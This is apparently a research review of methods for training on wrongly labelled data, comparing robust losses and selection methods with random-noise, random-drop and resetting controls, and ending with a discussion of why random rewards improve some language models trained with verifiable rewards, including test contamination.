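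Each epoch, the average of the two signals raises or lowers a sentence's noise by at most a tenth of its starting strength, and the noise stays between zero and twice that strength. Training lasts ten epochs, so a suspect sentence can reach the maximum and a trusted one zero only at the end of the run. If the two signals agree for the first five epochs, a suspect sentence then has three times the noise of a trusted one.

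At 60% corruption, a sentence's forgetting signal stays at −1 until the sentence has been forgotten three times, which takes at least six epochs. The −1 cancels a positive loss signal, so in the first half of training STGN can only take noise away from sentences with a low loss, not add it to the others.

The table gives test accuracy in per cent, with the reported deviations.

| Wrong labels | Measure | Plain Adam | Parameter-gradient noise | GCE | STGN |
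|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Peak | 51.15 ± 0.24 | 50.12 ± 0.11 | 51.06 ± 0.26 | 51.30 ± 0.67 |
| 20% | Late | 48.56 ± 0.15 | 49.56 ± 0.10 | 50.05 ± 0.46 | 50.44 ± 0.06 |
| 40% | Peak | 49.37 ± 0.69 | 47.56 ± 0.36 | 49.35 ± 0.18 | 49.52 ± 0.81 |
| 40% | Late | 41.35 ± 0.60 | 46.97 ± 0.33 | 46.85 ± 0.34 | 47.49 ± 0.83 |
| 60% | Peak | 40.26 ± 2.28 | 40.32 ± 0.51 | 34.52 ± 3.69 | 42.96 ± 1.96 |
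| 60% | Late | 30.61 ± 0.84 | 34.84 ± 1.16 | 29.68 ± 2.21 | 39.10 ± 1.93 |

Taking STGN as the method under test, the other approaches reproduced these shares of its late gain:

| Wrong labels | STGN's late gain | Parameter-gradient noise | SLN | GCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.88 points | 53% | 43% | 79% |
| 40% | 6.14 points | 92% | 87% | 90% |
| 60% | 8.49 points | 50% | 61% | −11% |

At 40% corruption, constant noise reproduced almost all of STGN's late gain, and the half-point difference between them is smaller than STGN's deviation. It also reproduced 102% of GCE's late gain. Alone, these results suggest that picking out wrong labels contributed very little. At 60% corruption, however, STGN led constant noise by 4.3 points, which is harder to attribute to chance.

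GCE did worse than plain training at 60% corruption. With five classes and uniform corruption, only 40% of labels are correct at this rate, so the network is unlikely to become confident in them, and GCE may have reduced the weight of correct labels along with wrong ones. The paper doesn't give the value of q, the strength of the constant noise or the number of runs, so poor tuning could also explain some of these differences.

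### Why noise looks better late than at the peak

A network's late accuracy depends on its peak accuracy and how far it then falls. At 40% corruption, accuracy fell from its peak to its late average by 8.0 points with plain Adam, 2.5 with GCE, 2.0 with STGN and only 0.6 with parameter-gradient noise. But parameter-gradient noise had the lowest peak of the four, 1.8 points below that of plain Adam.

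We would expect both results if noise mainly delays memorisation. At the peak, the network has memorised few wrong labels, so the noise has little to prevent, but it still lowers accuracy by disturbing the right labels. GCE and STGN avoided that loss at 20% and 40% corruption, but they had almost nothing to gain at the peak either. STGN raised peak accuracy by 0.15 points at both rates, too little to calculate a meaningful share reproduced by noise. STGN raised the peak substantially only at 60%, by 2.7 points. Parameter-gradient noise reproduced 2% of that gain and SLN 31%.

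Early stopping is competitive with all of these methods. Plain Adam's peak accuracy was higher than STGN's late accuracy at every corruption rate, by 0.7 points at 20%, 1.9 at 40% and 1.2 at 60%. The comparison somewhat favours plain training, because the peak is the best test-set accuracy from ten epochs.

Ou and Zhang made ordinary cross-entropy look robust on corrupted MNIST by raising or lowering a fixed learning rate alone. A low rate slows learning directly, and a high one strengthens the regularising effect of training on random batches. Their result makes it more plausible that parameter-gradient noise helped BERT partly by shrinking Adam's steps.

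### Which part of STGN does the work?

STGN differs from constant noise in its choice of sentences and also in dividing the noise by the class probabilities, which makes the noise depend on confidence. At a strength of 0.01, its starting value at 40% and 60% corruption, the noise is at most 0.006 on a class with probability 0.9 but can reach 0.5 on a class with probability 0.01. A confident prediction gives most classes a low probability, so it receives much more noise than an uncertain one. This discourages confidence whether the label is right or wrong, and Wu and colleagues found lower top probabilities under STGN than under plain training.

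Removing one of the two selection signals at a time lowered late accuracy by 0.3 to 0.9 points, a small loss next to STGN's late gains of 1.9 to 8.5 points. Each signal may compensate for the loss of the other, so these results don't show what would happen without selection. The missing test would turn off both signals, keep the division by probability, and give every sentence the same constant noise strength. If that version came close to STGN, most of the gain would come from the penalty on confidence.

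STGN fitted more of the correct labels and fewer of the wrong ones than SLN did at all three corruption rates, which is some direct evidence of selection. The paper doesn't plot this comparison for parameter-gradient noise, the strongest control at 20% and 40% corruption.

Wu and colleagues also applied STGN to GCE. The combination had the highest late accuracy of any method at 20% and 40% corruption (50.7% and 48.1%), but at 60% it reached 35.0%, below STGN with cross-entropy.

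STGN also helped with naturally occurring label errors. On an Estonian dataset for finding names of people, places and organisations, it raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 30.5 to 39.9 with the least accurate set of labels. A method that estimated the corruption from 400 clean examples reached 37.4. On three wikiHow tasks about the steps of everyday procedures, STGN improved accuracy by 0.6 to 1.9 points. These experiments had no constant-noise control, so they don't show why STGN helped.

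### Robust losses in 2025 and 2026

Newer losses have clearly overtaken GCE. Hu and Ma build theirs from two parts. The first rewards a high probability for the training label and penalises high probabilities for other labels. The second compares the training label with each remaining class, using only the two probabilities involved. This second part is meant to catch a side effect of memorisation, in which raising the probability of a wrong label also raises those of unrelated classes. The table shows one of their two losses, BQF, beside older methods and JAL, a robust loss from 2025. "Human" refers to errors by human annotators, taken from the noisiest available label set for CIFAR-10.

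| Dataset and corruption | Cross-entropy | Logit clipping | GCE | JAL | BQF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 40% uniform | 58.1% | 70.0% | 82.3% | 87.1% | 87.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% asymmetric | 73.6% | 73.3% | 72.8% | 79.7% | 81.1% |
| CIFAR-10, human | 61.8% | 70.0% | 75.3% | 81.2% | 81.8% |
| CIFAR-100, 40% uniform | 40.0% | 37.9% | 57.5% | 64.4% | 64.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 40% asymmetric | 41.8% | 39.4% | 41.9% | 56.7% | 60.3% |
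| CIFAR-100, human | 49.7% | 48.1% | 51.6% | 59.3% | 59.8% |

The gains over cross-entropy are large on these benchmarks but much smaller on Clothing1M, where cross-entropy reached 68.0%, GCE 69.1% and BQF 69.9%. Hu and Ma also plot accuracy during training and find that GCE's accuracy levels off or declines late under several kinds of corruption, as would be expected from its weights.

The cross-entropy baseline in these tables has probably memorised many wrong labels. It scored 58.1% on CIFAR-10 at 40% uniform corruption, whereas the early-stopped network of Bai and colleagues reached 70.8% at 50% corruption. The networks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a good part of the 30-point gain comes from avoiding the drop in accuracy late in training. In the BERT experiment, this was the part of the gain that constant noise reproduced best.

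Baseline results also vary widely between papers. On the same 50 classes of WebVision, Hu and Ma report 69.9% accuracy for GCE and 65.5% for cross-entropy, while Ye and colleagues report 58.2% for GCE and 68.5% for cross-entropy. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, logit clipping beat cross-entropy by 13 points on CIFAR-100 with 50% uniform corruption, but in Hu and Ma's it lost by 2 points at 40%. The choice of settings and training schedule can evidently affect accuracy as much as the choice of loss.

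Osband's horizon loss starts close to cross-entropy and moves towards MAE as the remaining training runs out. He argues that a hard example is worth the effort only if there is time left to learn it. The fixed losses above belong to the same family. GCE is a weighted mixture of horizon losses, and forward correction for uniform corruption is, up to constants, a horizon loss with a fixed horizon.

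On ImageNet, the horizon loss improved on cross-entropy by 3.3 points with 10% of the labels flipped and by 7.3 points with 50% flipped. On MNIST with 30% flipped, it reduced the final probability of the wrong labels to about a third of its value under cross-entropy. MAE also had a lower error than cross-entropy on MNIST when at least 20% of the labels were corrupted.

Osband tested whether the shrinking horizon was necessary. On MNIST, horizons that stayed constant or grew, with the same average length, gave at most a marginal gain. On ImageNet without added label corruption, no fixed horizon matched the shrinking one. These controls isolate the schedule well, but they don't rule out a simpler effect of smaller steps near the end of training. Osband acknowledges that his comparisons with cross-entropy don't separate this effect from that of the schedule. He also used test accuracy to choose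 the setting that determines the horizon's length, which may slightly inflate the result.

None of the main comparisons in these three papers includes a noise-injection control. Ye and colleagues and Hu and Ma compare their methods only with other losses and forms of clipping, and Osband compares his with cross-entropy, MAE and other horizons. Their results show that training on corrupted labels gives higher accuracy with the new losses than with the old ones. These experiments do not test how much of that advantage well-tuned noise would reproduce, either at peak accuracy or late in training.

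## Which other null controls separate selection from mere discarding?

Random gradient noise is a poor control for many robust methods. Co-teaching, for example, leaves out part of every batch rather than adding noise, so a fair control should leave out the same share without trying to find wrong labels. The table pairs each kind of method with a suitable control.

| Method | Null control | What the control keeps | What it removes |
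|---|---|---|---|
| Sample selection | Drop equally many examples at random | Amount of data per step | Choice of examples |
| Reweighting | Shuffle the weights among the examples | Average step size, spread of weights | Link between weight and label |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | Perturb the network's weights at random | Gradient measured at perturbed weights | Choice of direction |
| Elaborate regulariser | Early stopping, or a tuned learning rate and batch size | Shorter or slower training | The regulariser |
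| Noise on labels or logit gradients | Noise on the images or features | Random disturbance | Hiding of labels |

### Dropping examples at random

Suppose 400 of 1,000 training examples have wrong labels. Dropping 400 examples at random removes about 160 wrong labels and 240 right ones, so about 40% of the remaining 600 labels are still wrong. A selector that drops 300 wrong labels and 100 right ones leaves 100 wrong labels among 600, or about 17%. Both training sets have the same size, so if they led to the same test accuracy, finding the wrong labels would have contributed nothing to it.

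The control also has to drop examples in the same way as the method. Many selectors make a new selection in every batch. Dropping 40% of a batch at random and averaging the gradients of the rest leaves the average step unchanged but raises its variance by about two thirds, so the control is equivalent to training with smaller batches. If the code still divides by the full batch size, every step also shrinks by 40%, as it would with a lower learning rate. For a selector that rejects mostly the same examples in every epoch, a closer match is to drop 400 examples once, before training, so that the network never sees their labels.

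Liu, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Deep Neural Networks under Agnostic Corrupted Supervision*, analysed random dropping to work out what a selector has to achieve. Let a be both the share of wrong labels and the share of examples dropped. They prove that the average gradient of the remaining examples differs from the clean average by at most

C × [k(3a − 4a²)/(1 − a) + va/(1 − a)]

Here k is the length of the longest logit gradient among examples with clean labels, v is the length of the longest among the remaining examples with corrupted labels, and C limits how much the rest of the network magnifies them. For a = 0.4, the bracket is 0.93k + 0.67v. If the network has learned the classes well, k might be 0.1, while a wrong label that it confidently rejects gives v = 1.4. Random dropping probably leaves some of these labels in, which makes the bracket 1.04. Dropping the 40% of examples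 with the longest gradients reduces v to 0.1 and the bracket to 0.16. However, one hard image with a correct label can make k as large as v, and the bound then guarantees little for either approach.

Their method drops the examples with the longest logit gradients. Small-loss selection uses only the probability of the training label, but the gradient is also longer when the network gives one other class a high probability. The table shows accuracy averaged over the last ten epochs.

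| Dataset and corruption | Plain training | Small-loss selection | Gradient-length selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 50% uniform | 44.6% | 72.2% | 74.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 45% pair | 48.1% | 59.0% | 71.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 50% uniform | 20.5% | 37.9% | 38.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 45% pair | 27.7% | 27.6% | 33.3% |

These classification experiments have no random-drop baseline, but they contain some indirect evidence. On CIFAR-100 with 25%, 35% and 45% pair corruption, small-loss selection stayed within 0.2 points of plain training. Discarding that much data evidently did not raise late accuracy by itself, although the selector may have dropped useful hard images, which would hide a small benefit. On CIFAR-10 with 45% pair corruption, the two selectors ended more than 12 points apart. If both dropped the same share of examples, as their descriptions suggest, the amount discarded cannot explain this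 difference.

Accuracy also depends on how many examples are dropped. In the same pair-corruption setting, a two-network version of the method reached 65.1% when it dropped 35% of the examples, 73.8% at 45% and 79.4% at 55%. A random-drop control therefore needs to drop exactly the same fraction. Dropping too many examples can reduce accuracy. Training on only the lowest-loss example in each batch ended at 13% on CIFAR-10 with 50% uniform corruption, far below plain training.

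### Shuffling the weights

A method that reweights examples changes both the average size of a step and the balance between right and wrong labels. Shuffling the weights among examples separates these effects. Suppose, as before, that a ten-class network gives right labels a probability of 0.9 and wrong ones 0.02. GCE with q = 0.7 multiplies the gradients by 0.93 for right labels and 0.065 for wrong ones. With 40% of the labels wrong, the average multiplier is 0.58.

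If the experimenter shuffles these multipliers within every batch, right and wrong labels both get 0.58 on average, and a wrong label again pulls 9.8 times as hard as a right one. The control is then plain training at 58% of the learning rate, with some added randomness. The difference between GCE and the control measures the effect of linking weight to label, and the difference between the control and plain training measures the effect of smaller, noisier steps. The shuffle has to change at every step, because a fixed one would give some examples almost no weight for the whole run, much like dropping them.

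### Perturbing the network's weights at random

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) calculates two gradients for each update. It moves the network's weights a short distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, calculates the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020) introduced SAM to find flat regions of the loss, and also tested it on corrupted labels, where it beat all but one of the earlier methods designed for label noise.

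An obvious control moves the weights the same distance as SAM but in a random direction. This raises the training loss much less, because in a network with 11 million weights, a random step typically has only about 1/3,300 of its length along the gradient. *Revisiting Random Weight Perturbation for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2024) found that, in a network trained on CIFAR-10, a random perturbation had to be roughly 100 times as long as SAM's to raise the training loss by a similar amount. A random perturbation of equal length would therefore be almost the same as plain training, and we would learn little about SAM if it failed. A second control should match the rise in loss instead.

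On ImageNet without added label corruption, random perturbation at a larger radius reached 76.8% accuracy and SAM reached 77.2%. A version that averaged the random method with ordinary training reached 77.8%, so SAM's choice of direction was not essential there. A limited literature search found no published comparison of SAM with random perturbation on corrupted labels. In such a comparison, the random control might itself make training more robust to wrong labels. In the convergence proof of Li and colleagues, strong random perturbation leaves a term that more training does not remove, which could keep a network from fitting those labels.

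Baek, Kolter and Raghunathan (2024), in *Why is SAM Robust to Label Noise?*, tested SAM by removing parts of it. They used a version that perturbs the weights individually for each example, and separated SAM's effect on the logit gradient, p − y, from its effect on the Jacobian, which carries that gradient back to the weights.

SAM reweights examples through its effect on the logit gradient. In a linear model with two classes, it lowers the score of each training label by a constant. If that constant is 1, the magnitude of the logit gradient rises from 0.10 to 0.23 for a correct label that the model gives probability 0.9, but only from 0.90 to 0.96 for a wrong label with probability 0.1. The ratio of the wrong label's gradient to the correct label's therefore falls from nine to about four.

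This explanation of SAM's robustness failed when tested in a deep network, though it seems like a good one. Baek and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a common image network, on CIFAR-10 with 30% uniform corruption and recorded peak accuracy. In the last column, each version serves as a control for SAM.

| Training | Peak accuracy | Share of SAM's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 52.5% | 0% |
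| SAM's logit effect only | 54.1% | 10% |
| SAM's Jacobian effect only | 69.2% | 98% |
| Full SAM | 69.5% | 100% |
| Penalty on last-layer weights and features | 60.8% | 49% |

The penalty in the last row comes from their analysis of a two-layer linear network, where the Jacobian effect approximately penalises large weights in the last layer and large features entering it. Like logit clipping, the penalty keeps the logits small, which limits the loss on wrong labels. It reproduced half of SAM's gain without identifying which labels were wrong.

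In *Understanding SAM's Robustness to Noisy Labels through Gradient Down-weighting*, Luong, Nguyen and Tran (2024) studied individual network weights instead of whole examples. On CIFAR-10 with 50% uniform corruption, SAM reduced the gradient on 35–45% of the network's weights. The plain gradient on those weights increasingly resembled the gradient from wrong labels alone, with cosine similarity peaking at about 0.7. When they restored the plain gradient on those weights, the network memorised nearly 80% of the wrong labels by the end of training, compared with about 30% under SAM. Accuracy on correctly labelled training examples stayed about the same.

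The two findings are compatible because Baek and colleagues removed the reweighting of examples and measured peak accuracy, while Luong and colleagues removed a reduction that the Jacobian can also cause and measured late memorisation. But restoring the plain gradient also lengthens the steps, which could itself speed up memorisation. Shuffling SAM's reductions among the network's weights would test this, because it would keep the steps short but remove the link between the reductions and wrong labels.

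The same control would also work for SANER, an improved version of SAM that halves the gradient on the weights where SAM already reduces it. On CIFAR-100 with 50% uniform corruption, SANER raised peak accuracy from 61.2% to 66.3%. Halving the gradient on an equal number of randomly chosen weights would show how much of the five-point gain came from smaller steps.

### Early stopping and resetting

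For an elaborate regulariser, the simplest control is plain training that stops at the right time. *Stochastic Resetting Mitigates Latent Gradient Bias of SGD from Label Noise* (Bae, Song and Jeong, 2024) provides a stronger one. The method saves a checkpoint, a copy of the network's weights at the lowest validation loss so far. At each update, the weights return to the checkpoint with a small probability, here 0.001, and training continues from there with new random batches. Each reset discards the progress made since the checkpoint, but the method keeps all the labels and does not try to find the wrong ones.

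The researchers compared plain training and several robust methods with and without resetting on CIFAR-10 under uniform corruption. Two of the robust methods, early-learning regularisation (ELR) and SOP+, add penalties against memorisation, and here they ran without their best settings. In every case, the researchers chose the model with the lowest loss on corrupted validation labels, so even the plain baseline includes early stopping.

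| Wrong labels | Plain | Plain with resetting | GCE | ELR | SOP+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 84.8% | 90.0% | 90.6% | 91.2% | 94.1% |
| 40% | 80.8% | 86.3% | 85.3% | 88.8% | 89.9% |
| 60% | 72.9% | 79.5% | 76.2% | 84.6% | 85.0% |

As a control for GCE, resetting reproduced 90% of the gain at 20% corruption and exceeded it at the higher rates. It reproduced 56–81% of ELR's gain and 55–60% of SOP+'s. On CIFAR-100 with 40% corruption, it reproduced 72% of GCE's gain. Better control of when training stops and restarts can therefore provide much of the benefit of a robust loss. Resetting still depends on the network learning correct labels first, and it worked less well with checkpoints saved after the validation loss had started to rise.

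The figures may be somewhat optimistic, because the validation images appear to be the test images with corrupted labels. Resetting could benefit most from this, since it makes many attempts and keeps the best.

The idea comes from statistical physics. A searcher that moves partly at random can reach its target sooner by occasionally returning to its starting point. In one dimension, with distance L to the target, drift v towards it and random motion of strength D, resetting can shorten the search if Lv/(2D) is at most 1. With L = D = 1 and v = 1, one reset per unit of time reduces the average search time from 1 to 0.86. If the drift is four times as strong, the same resetting increases the average from 0.25 to 0.27.

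Smaller batches add random motion to training, and wrong labels weaken the drift towards a good solution. Consistent with this, Bae and colleagues found that resetting helped more when batches were smaller and more labels were wrong. Batch size therefore affects the results of controls as well as methods, so a fair comparison requires tuning batch size and learning rate for plain training too.

### Label privacy as noise of known strength

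Fresh gradient noise averages out over a long run, whereas label differential privacy limits what the whole run reveals about each label. Take two training sets that differ in a single label. For any set S of possible trained networks, the training procedure has to satisfy

Pr(network in S, first dataset) ≤ e^ε × Pr(network in S, second dataset) + δ

A small ε means that changing one label hardly changes the probability of any result, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. The guarantee holds even against someone who knows every other label.

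Randomised response, the oldest way to achieve this, changes the labels once before training. With K classes, it keeps each label with probability e^ε/(e^ε + K − 1) and otherwise replaces it with one of the others at random. The table shows the results calculated from this formula for ten equally likely labels, where each label carries 3.32 bits before randomisation.

| ε | Labels kept | Information left about each label |
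|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15.5% | 0.02 bits |
| 1 | 23.2% | 0.11 bits |
| 2 | 45.1% | 0.59 bits |
| 4 | 85.8% | 2.29 bits |

Randomised response limits what the network can reveal about the original labels, however long training lasts. But the replacement labels are fixed, so the network can memorise them. If 40% of the labels were already wrong, randomised response at ε = 2 would leave about 70% wrong. It hides the original labels by adding more wrong ones, so it is a harsh control for a robust method.

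Differentially private gradient descent (DP-SGD) is closer to the noise controls. It clips each example's gradient, adds Gaussian noise to the sum, and tracks the total privacy loss over all the steps. *LabelDP-Pro* (Ghazi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) improves on it by using the images, which are not secret. It calculates the gradients a random batch of images would produce under every possible label, then replaces the noisy gradient with the closest weighted average of these. This removes much of the noise that disturbs the network but does not help hide a label.

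On MNIST with correct labels, DP-SGD reached 85.6% accuracy at ε = 0.1, and the improved method reached 91.1%. At ε = 1, they reached 92.8% and 94.3%. If we ignore δ, ε = 0.1 means that an observer who considers all ten labels equally likely can raise the chance of guessing one correctly from 10% to at most 11%. A network can therefore learn to recognise most digits while revealing almost nothing about any single label.

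The same procedure could serve as a control on a corrupted dataset, although these experiments did not test robustness to wrong labels. The experimenter would train at several values of ε and treat the best accuracy as what a uniform limit on label information can achieve. If a robust method did clearly better, a uniform limit would not fully explain its gain. DP-SGD also clips gradients, so a run with clipping but no noise would be needed to separate the effects of clipping and noise.

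### Ignoring the wrong labels

Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) prove in *Label Noise* that, in some conditions, training as if every label were right is nearly the best possible strategy. Their theory depends on how clearly the corrupted labels still point to the true class. For each input, they take the gap in probability between the most probable corrupted label and each other class, and divide it by the corresponding gap for clean labels. The smallest ratio is the relative signal strength. For clear images in ten classes, it is 0.56 under 40% uniform corruption and 0.10 under 45% pair corruption. It is zero wherever the most probable corrupted label is wrong.

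Suppose the signal strength exceeds κ on all but a share u of the inputs. Apart from constants and logarithms, the expected error of the strategy exceeds the lowest possible error by at most

u + (1/κ)√(V/n)

where n is the number of training examples and V measures the capacity of the set of classifiers under consideration. No method that sees only the corrupted labels can guarantee much less in the worst case, since it faces an error of at least u(K − 1)/K plus a term of order (1/κ)√(1/n). By this formula, 45% pair corruption requires about 31 times as many examples as 40% uniform corruption for the same second term.

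The upper bound assumes that training finds the classifier with the fewest disagreements with the corrupted labels, and that the set includes the best possible classifier for those labels. The bound is useful only if V is small compared with n. A deep network trained from scratch has enough capacity to memorise its labels, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that robust methods often do much better in that setting.

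They therefore trained only a linear classifier, on fixed features from DINOv2, an image model pretrained without labels. On CIFAR-10 with 40% human errors, this reached 95.7%, compared with 96.3% for ProMix, a leading robust method. On CIFAR-100 with human errors, it reached 83.2%, compared with 73.8% for ProMix. The pretrained features probably account for much of that lead, because they were learned from other images. Training a robust method and an ordinary classifier on the same fixed features would show whether the robust method still helps when the classifier has little capacity to memorise.

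## What do random-reward controls show in the training of language models?

A language model can improve on a maths test even when its answers are rewarded at random. In the best-known experiment, random rewards produced 74% of the gain that correct rewards did. Random gradient noise did far worse as a control for LIMIT, but LIMIT's classifier had to learn the digits from scratch, whereas a language model has already learned a great deal from pretraining, its first stage of training on huge amounts of text. Further training can bring out skills the model seldom used or answers it had memorised, even if the rewards carry no information.

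### How a checker trains a model

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on problems, mostly in maths and coding, whose answers a program can check. The model writes several answers to each problem, and the program compares each one with a reference answer and gives it a reward of 1 or 0. Training then makes the rewarded answers more likely.

Most of the studies below use an algorithm called GRPO, which compares each answer with others in a group of answers to the same problem. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right answers get an advantage of +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If all eight get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

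Errors can enter the reward through the reference answer or the checker. A wrong reference answer, like a corrupted label, stays wrong throughout training, so every response that repeats the mistake earns a reward. A faulty checker may reject right answers or accept wrong ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of such errors. On MATH-500, a standard test of 500 maths problems, one rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of the right answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model used as the checker rejected 16.2% of the right answers and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones.

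A random reward is the null control for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It keeps the problems, the model's own answers and the training algorithm, but replaces the checker with a new coin toss for each answer. Unlike the noise controls for classifiers, which added noise to a real signal, this control removes the signal entirely.

In theory, such training should achieve nothing. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, describe a checker by one number:

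J = share of right answers rewarded − share of wrong answers rewarded

A checker's J is the share of correct answers it accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. A perfect checker has J = 1, one that flips 40% of its verdicts at random has J = 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and a coin toss has J = 0. In one mathematical model of GRPO, accuracy rises if J is positive, falls if it is negative, and drifts without direction at zero. When a small Qwen model was trained to write Python code, progress turned into decline at about J = 0, as predicted. Gupta and Joshi report a similar pattern from another study. Qwen2.5-7B reached 75.9% on MATH-500 without flipped rewards and 72.0% with rewards flipped on 40% of questions, but learned nothing with 50% flipped.

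### Gains from a coin toss

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found an exception. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model with seven billion weights and extra pretraining on maths, varying only the reward rule. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training. The last column of the table is calculated from the published gains.

| Reward | What earns it | Gain on MATH-500 | Share of the gain from correct rewards |
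|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Matching the reference answer | 29.1 points | 100% |
| Majority vote | Matching the model's own most common answer | 27.1 points | 93% |
| Incorrect | Matching a common answer marked as wrong | 24.1 points | 83% |
| Random | A coin toss | 21.4 points | 74% |
| Format | Putting any answer in the required box | 13.8 points | 47% |

Random rewards took longer to raise accuracy than the other rewards. The probability of a reward hardly mattered, since randomly rewarding 70%, 30% or even 0.1% of answers eventually raised accuracy by 15 to 20 points. Rewarding no answers had no effect, as expected, because all the advantages were then zero.

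The gain didn't carry over to the Llama 3 and OLMo2 model families, which improved very little or got worse under random rewards. The OLMo2 models gained substantially only from correct rewards. If Shao and colleagues had tested only Qwen2.5-Math, RLVR would have seemed barely to need correct answers, whereas results from OLMo2 alone would have made correct answers seem essential.

### Clipping and existing habits

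Shao and colleagues trace the gain from random rewards to habits the model learned in pretraining. Before any RLVR, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, although it could not run the code and had to guess the output. These answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28% for answers without code. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%.

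Changing how often Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote code also changed its accuracy. Making every answer begin with a sentence announcing the use of Python raised accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. The same sentence lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%, because that model did not already use code in a helpful way. But code can't fully explain the gains from training. When Shao and colleagues rewarded incorrect answers only if they contained no Python, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained as much on MATH-500 as before.

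Random rewards don't themselves favour code, so Shao and colleagues attribute the preference to clipping, a part of GRPO that the basic theory of Rad and colleagues leaves out. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and GRPO divides each token's current probability by its probability when the model wrote the answer. Once this ratio leaves a set range, such as 0.8 to 1.2, GRPO drops any update that would push it further out but keeps those that push it back. Inside the range, random rewards raise and lower the ratio equally often, so their effects cancel out on average. Outside it, the only updates left are those that lower a ratio above the range or raise one below it.

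Clipping becomes lopsided for a token the model is already confident about. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a token with a probability of 0.85. Its upper limit is 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02, which no probability can reach, so the downward correction never applies. Its lower limit is 0.68, and below that only updates that raise the probability have an effect. A token with a probability of 0.5 has limits at 0.4 and 0.6, and the correction works in both directions. Over many updates, clipping can therefore strengthen whatever the model was already likely to write.

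Shao and colleagues tested this by removing clipping in three ways. None of these runs showed the same rise in accuracy and code use over 650 steps. However, runs without clipping varied widely with the random seed, and some improved or got worse by chance, so the test is suggestive but not decisive.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, reject the explanation that clipping produces the gains from random rewards. They derive an upper bound on the effect of clipping and conclude that it is too weak to teach the model anything useful. They argue that clipping makes the model's answers less varied, which doesn't improve accuracy by itself. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, so a habit peculiar to Qwen2.5-Math can't explain every case. The bound is less conclusive than it seems, because it is small only if the training step is small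 compared with the lowest probability the model gives to any token. That probability can be tiny in a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens.

### Had the model seen the test?

Wu, Zhang and colleagues offer the simpler explanation that Qwen2.5 had seen the test questions during pretraining. They gave models the first 60% of each question and asked them to continue. The table shows how often a model reproduced the rest word for word, and how often it answered correctly from the partial question alone.

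| Model | Test | Rest of question reproduced | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 54.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama3.1-8B | MATH-500 | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama3.1-8B | LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0.0% | 1.0% |

This is strong evidence that Qwen had memorised much of MATH-500, since LiveMathBench appeared after the model and Qwen could not complete any questions from it. The newer Qwen3 models gave similar results to Qwen2.5.

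Even if a model has memorised a test, random rewards may raise its score for some other reason than retrieving the memorised answers. To check, Wu, Zhang and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with up to 20 steps, which could not have been in any model's training data. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems of a given length and tested it on 300 others. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and surpassed the best of 16 attempts it had made before this training. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly ruined performance.

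However, the experiment changed more than the novelty of the questions. Shao and colleagues had trained on ordinary maths problems and tested on MATH-500, whereas this experiment used long sums with decimal answers for both training and testing, a different task from competition maths. The correct reward also differed, because it gave partial credit for answers close to the right one. A cleaner comparison would keep the original training problems and change only the test.

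Shao and colleagues' own results come close to that. On the AIME 2024 competition, random rewards raised accuracy by 10.2 points, 67% of the 15.3-point gain from correct rewards. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than all the models in the study, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Wu, Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 20% of the AIME 2024 questions when given the first 60% of their text, but none of the 2025 questions. The gain from random rewards was therefore smaller on the questions the model had not memorised, which supports the contamination explanation. But each competition has only 30 questions, so one question is worth 3.3 points.

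*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) starts from the same idea, that spurious rewards switch Qwen2.5 from reasoning to retrieving stored answers, and looks for the mechanism inside the model.

### A strong model or a badly prompted one?

The remaining explanation, that Qwen2.5-Math is good enough at maths to benefit from almost any training, does not fit the results on the new arithmetic problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues argue that if it were right, random rewards should have helped there too. Qwen was clearly stronger than Llama on these problems, since only Qwen learned to beat its own best of 16 attempts, but random rewards did not reliably help it.

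The way a test presents its questions may also hide a skill the model already has. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the results in seven popular reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official and standardised test results. Most of the papers reported much lower accuracy for the untrained models than those results showed, and in several cases the trained model scored below the properly tested untrained one. Much of the gain may come from learning to give answers in the format the test requires. Wu, Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen's chat template, the standard layout for a conversation, greatly lowered the untrained model's accuracy. Training with RLVR mostly brought accuracy back to its level without the template.

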